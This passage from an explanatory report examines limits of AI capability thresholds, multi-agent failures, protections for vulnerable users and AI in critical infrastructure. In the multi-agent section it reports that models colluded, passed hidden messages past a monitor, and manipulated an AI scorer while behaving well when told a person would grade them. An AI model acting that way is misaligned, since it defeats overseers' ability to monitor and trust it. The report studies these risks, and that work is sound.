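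| Better data | Further training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% of the original training |

These figures are historical and were rough even in 2023. Davidson and colleagues calculated them from other researchers' published results and did not have high confidence in any single figure. The gains are also narrow, since a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training tends to help with almost everything.

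The cost estimates matter more for thresholds. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. Some methods of improving a trained model cost less than 0.01% of the original training, which would be under $5,000 for GPT-4. Thousands of organisations could afford that, though very few could train such a model.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it answers. They do not quantify the shift. Developers do much of this work before release and can test the result, so the problem for a threshold applied at release is what outsiders add later.

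Outsiders can sometimes change a model's behaviour a great deal just by giving it new instructions. In the Oxford experiment of 2026, new instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7 from a low score to the maximum for helping users check its answers, but did not change GPT-4o's score. A developer therefore cannot account for later improvements by adding the same allowance to every model's score. However, the experiment measured a behaviour, so the result may not carry over to hard tasks such as finding software flaws.

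### When agents deal with one another

Harm can also arise when nobody combines systems on purpose. Suppose patients use assistants to book medical appointments. An assistant that reserves three slots and later cancels two serves its own patient well. But if 60 patients' assistants do this at a practice with 100 slots, they will try to reserve 180, and some people who need an appointment will find none. Each assistant works as its maker intended, and booking an appointment would not cross any capability threshold.

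Hammond and colleagues divide such failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others, as with the appointments. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers keeping prices high.

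Most cases observed outside the laboratory involve software much simpler than today's agents. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. A later study found that adoption raised profit margins by 9% in areas with competing stations, and by 28% where there were only two. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. Such software doesn't need to be programmed to collude, because it can learn that high prices are profitable.

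In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. High-speed trading programs made the crash worse, although recent studies conclude that they did not cause it. The programs traded so fast that people had little time to notice a problem and step in. In a harmless case from 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million.

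Experiments with language models show related behaviour, but each has limits.

- For a test of miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The design made a clash likely, but a real deployment could easily do the same.
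- In a test of shared resources such as a lake full of fish, even the most advanced of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.
- In war games with eight simulated countries, all five of the models that researchers tried showed some escalation.
- GPT-4 managed to pass hidden messages to another model, under the eyes of an equally capable monitor, 26% of the time. GPT-3.5 managed 18%. This bears on collusion, because a deployer who reads the agents' messages may still not know what they are telling each other.

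A further experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows that a model's behaviour can depend on whom it is dealing with. They trained a small Llama 2 model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another language model would do the scoring, but never when told that a person would, so a test with human judges would have missed the behaviour.

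These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier in artificial settings, so they show that the failures are possible but not how common they are. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described the evidence on collusion and correlated failures among agents as limited. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating. But they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because these problems come from the agents' incentives, and more capable agents will act on the same incentives more effectively.

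### Whether a group could become generally capable

Groups of agents might also gain abilities that none of their members has. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills and tools. It also argues that most safety research wrongly assumes AGI will appear in a single system.

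In one example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse the trends, and a coordinating agent assigns this work and writes the summary.

Someone could have given all of these tools to one agent, which weakens the example. It is more useful as a warning about permissions, because an office that denies its agent a payment tool gains little if the agent can ask another agent to make the payment.

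The economic part of the argument is stronger. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper, specialised ones. Common standards for connecting agents make it easier for these models to find one another and share work. General ability could then grow slowly across the network, or appear suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up tasks.

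A combination of models, tools and agents might have no single developer or release date, and therefore no obvious moment for a capability test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. This monitoring would probably need records from many companies, and no single developer has them all.

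All of this is a projection. Tomašev and colleagues say that their proposals concern a large future network, not the agents in use today. The hypothesis also matters less if single models become generally capable first, because testing one model could reveal that ability. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which a group of advanced agents had acted as an agent in its own right. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated, but coordination alone does not make a group generally capable.

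### Testing with tools, and what it leaves out

Developers can reply that they do not test bare models, since Google and OpenAI both add supporting software to their tests. This is a good answer for tools that exist when the test is run, because a model that stays far below a threshold even with the best current tools is much less worrying than one that nobody has tested with tools.

Developers cannot test a model in combination with models that do not exist yet. Suppose a developer tests its model in March and another company releases a more capable, less cautious one in June. People can then combine the two to do things they could not do before, even though the first model has not changed. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt therefore want developers to keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use, since any new release could create a new risk.

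Even among the combinations that already exist, there are too many to test them all. The 19,388 public tool servers that Stein counted form about 188 million pairs, and testing them all at one per second would take about six years. Most of these pairs are harmless, and testers can concentrate on those that fit a known threat, but they may miss a dangerous pair if neither tool looks dangerous on its own.

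A safety buffer is the usual way to allow for a model's unknown abilities. Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023 that protections should start below the level of ability known to be dangerous. Google's alert thresholds work similarly, and Google says it may adjust them if progress makes the buffer too small. It also acknowledges that others may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than it does.

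Nobody has a good way to decide how large the buffer should be. Gains in the 2023 review ranged from about 5 to well over 20, even for methods that researchers had already studied. Testers who use the best current tools need a smaller buffer because it only has to cover later improvements, but they still have to guess how large those improvements will be.

A buffer on one model's ability does little to prevent failures between agents, because a more capable agent is not necessarily more likely to cause one. The direct remedy is to test different companies' agents together. Hammond and colleagues note that companies may be reluctant to do this for commercial reasons, and suggest that governments could help through their AI safety institutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also raises the concern about commercial sensitivity, and describes current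 frameworks as only beginning to address deployments with many agents.

Some protections do not depend on predicting how models, tools and agents will be combined. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses when a group of agents starts to behave outside set limits, much as an exchange temporarily halted trading during the 2010 flash crash. An exchange can do this because all its trades pass through it. Agents that deal with one another across the open internet have no such central point, so someone would have to build one before a pause could work.

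## Users who are more easily harmed

The calculations so far use the same chance of harm for every user, but an answer that helps one person can injure another. For example, a chatbot asked for a strict diet might give a plan that would suit an overweight adult but could seriously harm a 14-year-old with an eating disorder who asked the same question.

Minors tend to judge risks and control impulses less well than adults. A careless answer that would only annoy most people could contribute to the suicide of someone in a mental health crisis. A patient without a clinician may not be unusually fragile, but nobody with medical training sees the advice before the patient follows it. In the risk sum, being young or in crisis mainly raises $h_i$, the severity of the harm, while lacking a clinician mainly raises $f_i$, the chance that nothing stops the harm in time.

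### What an average hides

The average chance of harm is the chance in each group of users, weighted by the group's share of conversations:

$$\bar{p} = \sum_g w_g \, p_g$$

Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations with typical users causes harm, 1 in 1,000 conversations with people in crisis causes harm, and 0.1% of all conversations are with people in crisis.

| | Typical users | People in crisis | Everyone |
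|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, out of a billion | 999 million | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Chance of harm in each | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 91,000 |
| Harmful conversations | 9,990 | 1,000 | 10,990 |

The crisis group raises the average by only about 10%, although its risk is a hundred times higher. A developer who watches only the average could easily mistake the increase for noise.

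Average risk can even fall while the crisis group's risk rises. An update that made the model 15% safer for typical users but doubled the risk for people in crisis would look like an improvement, because average risk would fall by about 4.5%.

Random testing has the same weakness. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 100 with people in crisis, and there is a 90% chance that none of those would go wrong. By the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 crisis conversations without a failure to show that the group's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A random sample would need about three million conversations to include that many, so testing the group separately takes far fewer conversations.

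OpenAI's first figures on teenage use, from October 2026, show low average use, but the number of heavy users could still be large. Teens spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours in a row, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT every week. If so, up to two million of them could be heavy users.

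### One answer, rated for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much a safety rating depends on knowing the user. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro health and money questions modelled on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

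When rated without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients and 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability. The rating without a profile therefore slightly understated how safe some answers were for clients with low vulnerability.

Real users may describe their situation, so in a second experiment the team added up to five personal facts to each question and collected new answers. The score for highly vulnerable clients rose to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. The choice of facts made no significant difference, partly because the facts users said they would mention were mostly the ones professionals considered important.

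The exact scores deserve little weight, because nobody checked the rating model against expert judgement. Kempermann and colleagues take the consistent pattern across three models and two subjects as some evidence that the ratings are reliable, but the same model gave every rating, so a bias in that model would also produce a consistent pattern. The direction of the result is easier to believe, since advice on debt is riskier for someone who cannot afford a mistake.

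### A randomized trial of medical advice

The strongest evidence on patients without a clinician comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026), an Oxford-led trial that measured people's decisions. It examined whether language models help ordinary people work out what is wrong with them and where to seek care.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones and pneumonia and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider.

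The team randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person handled up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming one condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

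The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios directly, without a participant in between, and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

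Participants using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher. Model users chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The models' knowledge was lost first in the conversation itself, because participants often left out what the model needed to know. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out relevant information. In seven of those, the participant added more later. The models also made mistakes, such as recommending the Australian emergency number. In one pair of conversations, two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words. It told the participant who mentioned that the headache came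 on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

The rest was lost when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7% were on the list, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

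Two common substitutes for testing with real people would not have revealed this. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where participants using it scored below 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than the real participants, and how often they did so in each scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

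The trial tested models from 2024. Newer ones would probably score higher on their own, though Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. The participants were pretending to be ill, and real fear and pain might make patients describe their symptoms better or worse. Nobody acted on the advice, so the trial measured wrong decisions, not injuries. It also does not show that a clinician would solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

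Users may not notice the problem either. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done no better. A deployer that relies on satisfaction surveys could therefore conclude that its medical assistant works well.

The gap between a model's knowledge and what a novice can do with it may raise or lower the risk, depending on the user. A patient is harmed when the model's help fails, but an unskilled attacker may get less help than the model's test scores suggest, which is one reason to measure uplift with real people.

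### How many users show signs of a crisis

The most detailed figures on people in a mental health crisis come from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated the share of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table converts these shares to numbers of people, based on one billion weekly users. ChatGPT had passed that number by September 2026, according to an OpenAI figure cited in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026).

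| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week, at one billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) used the older count of 900 million users and arrived at 1.35 million people with suicidal plans or intent. Both totals assume the shares have not changed since October 2025. OpenAI described further safety work in May 2026 but did not update the shares.

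The shares are the company's own estimates, and outsiders cannot check them without access to the conversations. OpenAI calls them initial and warns that they may change materially. The rows cannot be added up because one user can appear in several. The signs are not diagnoses, and OpenAI accepts some false positives to catch more real cases. Suppose 0.1% of users are in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. The measured share would be 0.19%, nearly double the true one, and more than half the people flagged would not be in crisis.

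The figures count people in distress, not people harmed by ChatGPT, and some of them may have found help through it. Many young people have few alternatives. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a government study in which 18.1% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023, and 40% of those received no treatment. It also cites a survey in which 13.1% of people aged 13 to 21 asked AI for mental health advice. A single user can easily be a minor, in crisis and without a clinician.

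There is better evidence that the models' answers have improved. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models follow its policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Outside researchers also found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, which had an update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for flattering users.

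If each of the 1.5 million people with signs of suicidal planning received one relevant reply a week, and 1% of those replies fell short, there would be 15,000 poor replies a week. This is only an illustration, because simulated conversations may be harder or easier than real ones, and a reply can break a policy without hurting anyone. Experts also disagree about what counts as a good reply. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI in 2025 agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

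### Using what a person said earlier

The system can respond to a crisis only if it recognizes one, and a single message may not be enough to show it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that an ordinary request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. A question about the height of a bridge, for example, may come from a tourist or from someone who wrote an hour ago that they wanted to die.

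OpenAI has a model write "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult in later chats. In its tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that ran across several conversations. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so a mistaken note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone later. OpenAI says it keeps the summaries only for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

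### Guessing who is under 18

Age is harder to establish, since many children claim to be adults when they sign up. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced a system that uses signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, and their stated age to estimate whether they are a minor. If the estimate is under 18, or the company is unsure, ChatGPT restricts material such as graphic violence, sexual role play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting.

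Since August 2026, these accounts have received ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes break reminders, study tools, and controls that let a parent with a linked account set quiet hours and get alerts about some dangerous situations. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, describes the teen version as a set of settings, prompts and filters, not a separate model.

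The Journal reported, according to The Decoder, that the age system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With 100 million minors using the service each week, that would leave 12 million without the protections. The report dates from March 2026, and the system may have improved since.

The Institute's own test was less encouraging. Its staff registered accounts as adults and, over a week, sent 982 prompts that pointed to a teenage user, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. Some prompts stated that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but no account switched to the teen version. The system relies partly on long-term patterns, which a week of test prompts may not reproduce. Even so, stating an age is the clearest signal a user can give, and ChatGPT's acknowledgement could lead a parent or child to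 assume that the protections were on.

The system can also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version, who may have to send an official ID or a selfie video to Persona, an outside verification company, to regain the adult version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that a new estimate can move an account to the teen version even if it has long had the adult one. If the system misjudged 1% of 900 million adults, nine million people would have to choose between restricted answers and giving up more personal data. A stricter setting would miss fewer minors but put more adults in that position.

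The privacy objection is strongest for people who most need anonymity, such as someone asking about an abusive partner. Age prediction intrudes less than demanding an ID from everyone, because most adults never have to prove their age. But the company still has to analyse how all its users behave, and the Institute says the signals include the topics of their conversations. Adults wrongly placed in the teen version also have a reason to report the mistake, while teenagers wrongly placed in the adult version usually do not.

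### Parental controls and alerts

Protections for teenagers can fail even when a system correctly identifies them as teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parent accounts, and held conversations on them that escalated to explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. No parent account received an alert during the one-hour tests. The whole assessment produced only four alerts, all from older accounts with weeks of such conversations.

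OpenAI disputes the result. It told reporters that linking accounts and activating alerts may take hours, and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. According to The Korea Times, Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Outsiders cannot settle this without the account records. But by OpenAI's own account, a parent who links an account during an emergency may have no protection for hours.

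The Institute also ran the same crisis prompts before and after the teen version launched. Referrals to a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific health professional fell from 68% to 58%, according to The Indian Express. The average reading level of the replies rose by about two school grades, which could make the advice harder for a 13-year-old to follow. OpenAI may have made other changes to ChatGPT over those weeks, so the teen version may not have caused all of the decline. The Institute takes some funding from makers of the products it evaluates, but says it controls its own findings.

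OpenAI has little evidence that break reminders work. The company reports that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway. The Institute's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts.

Alerts also depend on a parent who links the account and responds well. A teenager whose distress comes from home may have no such parent, and may tell the chatbot less if doing so could trigger an alert. For these users, the quality of the chatbot's reply matters more.

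Some protections do not require the system to identify who is at risk. A crisis line added to an ambiguous reply takes most readers only a few seconds to read, so a company can include it for everyone. Refusing to discuss diets would deprive far more people of something useful, so it makes sense only for users who are likely to be at risk. The decision is easier for a deployer with a narrower audience. The maker of a homework app already knows that its users are children and can apply the strictest settings to every account without checking ages.

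## General-purpose models in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure consists of systems, such as power grids, waterworks and hospitals, whose failure would seriously damage security, the economy or public health. When an AI system causes such a failure, it can hurt people who never used the AI system and had no chance to notice its mistake. A power company could use the same general-purpose model to tidy its old records and to advise the engineers who run its grid, and a capability threshold would treat the two uses alike.

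### What the same error rate costs in different jobs

An operator can compare such uses by estimating the average yearly loss from the system's errors:

$$L = n \times e \times (1-c) \times h$$

Here $n$ is the number of decisions the system makes or advises on in a year, $e$ is its error rate, $c$ is the share of errors that people or other equipment catch in time, and $h$ is the average harm from an error that gets through. The result, the consequence-weighted risk, is the earlier risk sum applied to one kind of error over a year. All the figures in this table are invented.

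| | Archive | Control-room adviser | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Errors a year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share caught in time | None | 95% | None |
| Cost of each uncaught error | $100 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Average yearly loss | $1,000 | $5 million | $100 million |

To match the archive's yearly loss of $1,000, the adviser could make only one error in 5 million decisions, and the system in direct control only one in 100 million. A new model that made a tenth as many errors would be a great improvement on most benchmarks, but the system in direct control would still lose $10 million a year.

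The average also doesn't show when losses occur. The adviser lets through one error every two years on average, so a given year has a 61% chance of passing without a loss. A manager could easily conclude that the system was safe after two years without a loss, which would happen more than a third of the time.

The average cost per error can be just as misleading. If 999 of every 1,000 uncaught errors cost nothing and the other causes a $10 billion blackout, the average is $10 million. With one uncaught error every two years, a single control room would have such a blackout once in 2,000 years on average, but 200 control rooms with the same adviser would have one every ten years.

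Two deployments with the same average loss may not be equally acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) revisits the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr observed that people may consider it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although the number of lost days is the same. People may also object more to one accident with many deaths than to the same number of deaths spread over many accidents. Average loss does not reflect either preference.

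Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and let others decide which are acceptable. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life, and a much lower target for designers. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that nobody has settled comparable limits for AI through public debate, and that AI companies are setting them instead. The capability thresholds described earlier are an example, since each company chooses its own and can revise them.

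### Deriving the failure rate from the hazard

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, gives makers of industrial safety equipment a procedure for deciding how reliable a device must be. The standard mainly concerns safety functions, such as an automatic shut-off, that rarely have to act but must bring a plant to a safe state when they do. The University of Edinburgh lecture *ISO 61508 Development* (2024) explains that engineers first estimate how often the harmful event would happen with no protection and decide how often they can tolerate it. The ratio of the two is the risk reduction the safety function must provide.

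Suppose a tank of toxic liquid would overflow once in ten years without a shut-off, and the operator will tolerate one overflow in 50,000 years. The shut-off must reduce the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed. Now suppose the same shut-off guards a water tank that would overflow just as often, but sits above an empty storeroom, where one overflow in 500 years is acceptable. It may then fail once in every 50 times. The valve, sensor and software are identical, but the toxic tank needs a shut-off 100 times more reliable.

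The standard groups these requirements into four safety integrity levels. The last column of the table uses the rule of three to give the number of failure-free demands needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a device meets the least strict rate in its level.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | about 30 |
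| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | about 30,000 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes 29,956 demands without a failure. At one demand a month, the test would take about 2,500 years, and a single failure would raise the number needed to about 47,000. Engineers therefore rarely wait for such a record and instead calculate the failure rate of the hardware. PR electronics, which makes industrial electronics, says the important inputs include how often staff test the device and how many faults each test can find.

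This calculation does not work for software. itemis, a software company, explains that the numerical levels cover random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, and that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to faults in a specification or a program. The standard therefore also sets requirements for the development process at each level. A language model fits badly with both parts of this approach. Its errors resemble software faults more than wear, because every copy may mishandle the same unusual input. Its developer also has no specification of the right answer to everything an operator might ask, so it is hard to check the development process against one.

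Statistical testing is still possible but slow. The adviser in the first table would need three years to accumulate 30,000 error-free decisions, and if the developer updated the model in the second year, the earlier record would be evidence about a model no longer in use. A simulator could present 30,000 situations in days, but the result would hold only for situations like the simulated ones.

Systems that act continuously must meet failure limits per hour instead of per demand. Even at level 1, the lowest, the limit is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The hypothetical model in direct control makes an error every 876 hours, so if all its errors were dangerous, its failure rate would be more than 100 times that limit.

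IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) does not directly specify how well a model must perform as an adviser, because an adviser is not a safety function. But its procedure leaves the choice of safety integrity level to someone who knows the hazard. According to ABB, an industrial equipment supplier, the operator chooses the level and the supplier designs a system to meet it. Part 5 of the standard offers several methods for choosing the level, and the right one depends on the industry and the circumstances. By contrast, an AI developer sets a capability threshold before anyone has specified the plant where the model will be used.

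### How a local error becomes a cascade

The harm from an error, $h$, also depends on how far the error spreads. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling will have serious accidents however carefully people run them.

Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and staff cannot easily see. For example, a pump and an alarm may seem unrelated but share a power supply. Tight coupling means one step follows another quickly, with little slack, so staff have no time to think. Staff may be puzzled by a failure in a complex but loosely coupled system, but they can pause work until they understand it. If a system is tightly coupled but simple, a failure spreads fast along a path that engineers expected and can block in advance. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled,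 a failure spreads before anyone understands it, and a reasonable response may make it worse.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water that the reactor needed. Each fault was minor compared with the result, a partly melted core.

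A simple model shows how much coupling matters. Suppose each failed component causes $r$ others to fail on average. One initial failure then leads to a total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

failures on average, as long as $r$ is below one. If each component feeds four others, and staff or protective devices stop 80% of the failures from spreading, $r$ is 0.8 and the average total is five. If they stop only 70%, $r$ is 1.2, and the failure can run through the whole system. Anything that leaves people less time to react, including a faster controller, could move a system across that line.

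AI agents can add to both complexity and coupling. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies in other countries, describes agentic systems as often consisting of "tightly coupled, interdependent components", in which an unnoticed incompatibility can make the whole system fail. In one hypothetical scenario, a small flaw makes several agents keep replanning and handing unclear tasks to one another until they strain computing resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, others accept these as true, and one of them picks a malicious tool that compromises another agent. Each step in the scenario resembles a known weakness.

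None of this requires a model with unwanted goals. Stix and colleagues expect that "pure malfunctions" might still occasionally occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem, because they are hard to rule out in advance.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because it offers no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. Other researchers have pointed to organisations, such as aircraft carriers, that run complex and tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents. They attribute this partly to constant training, so the theory may be too pessimistic about organisations that keep their staff in practice. If so, it matters whether an AI system leaves staff enough work to stay in practice.

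### Where language models advise and where they act

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Power companies and factories used machine learning long before the current language models. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts these uses with the Purdue model, which divides an industrial site into levels, from sensors and other field devices at level 0 to ordinary business networks at levels 4 and 5.

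Predictive models, which learn from measurements to forecast values or spot faults, typically work at levels 0 to 3. For example, they balance loads in a local controller or estimate when a machine will need maintenance. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. None of the uses in CISA's table puts a language model in direct control of plant equipment.

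The best-documented uses in electricity are advisory. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, describes VoltWrite, a private generative AI system that the Dairyland Power Cooperative built and now offers to other rural cooperatives. In one use, field inspectors wear augmented-reality glasses linked to VoltWrite. A wrong answer could mislead an inspector, but the system does not switch any equipment in this use.

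Language models are also being developed for power grid control rooms. An earlier report by NREL, a US energy laboratory now called NLR, described its eGridGPT project as the first research effort to apply them to control room decisions. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presented a successor tool that helps with alarms and runs on local machines, which avoids sending grid data to an outside company. These tools still only give advice, but NLR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* lists "predictive online control" alongside decision support among the things that generative AI could provide.

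A post on Energy Central, a forum for the power industry, goes further. It argues that an AI agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the main North American grid, because nobody can fully audit a language model or be certain of having fixed a problem in it. The post responds to a suggestion that the grid's reliability rules should treat AI agents like employees who have passed a background check and training, with full electronic access to critical systems. It does not object to staff using AI in their own work. This is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the difficulty of applying IEC 61508 to a language model.

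Stein's data on agent tools, described earlier, show a similar split. Medical tools do not authorise prescriptions, while a growing number of finance tools can make payments rather than only give advice.

Neither CISA nor Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, describes a language model running a water plant or a transport network. Sheh and Stanley, who work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), include autonomous vehicles among their examples, but pair them with redundant safety systems and "deterministic fail-safe controllers", which always respond to the same situation in the same way. Operators may have systems they haven't described publicly, so these omissions are weak evidence that none exist.

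An operator may also acquire AI without choosing a model. CISA notes that some operational technology devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. Stewart and colleagues report that large utilities can test several tools and have more structured risk management, while smaller ones often buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to have them changed. Many smaller utilities are also more lightly regulated, so they can adopt new technology faster. The utilities with the fewest people to check an AI system may therefore be among the first to depend on one.

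### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries issued guidance on AI for critical infrastructure operators. They advise operators to understand AI, to check whether an established technology would do a particular job before considering AI for it, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

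Their firmest statement on language models is that these "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT environments. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information. They also mention that the risk of cascading failure is greater when AI couples actions more tightly. The advice restricts a use, so it applies whether a model has crossed every capability threshold or none.

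Most of the practical measures limit the harm an error can do. The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI system without giving the system permanent access to the plant, so that an attacker who takes over the AI system does not gain a path to the equipment. They want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual operation. They also want staff to be able to check the system's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or what they can see and hear.

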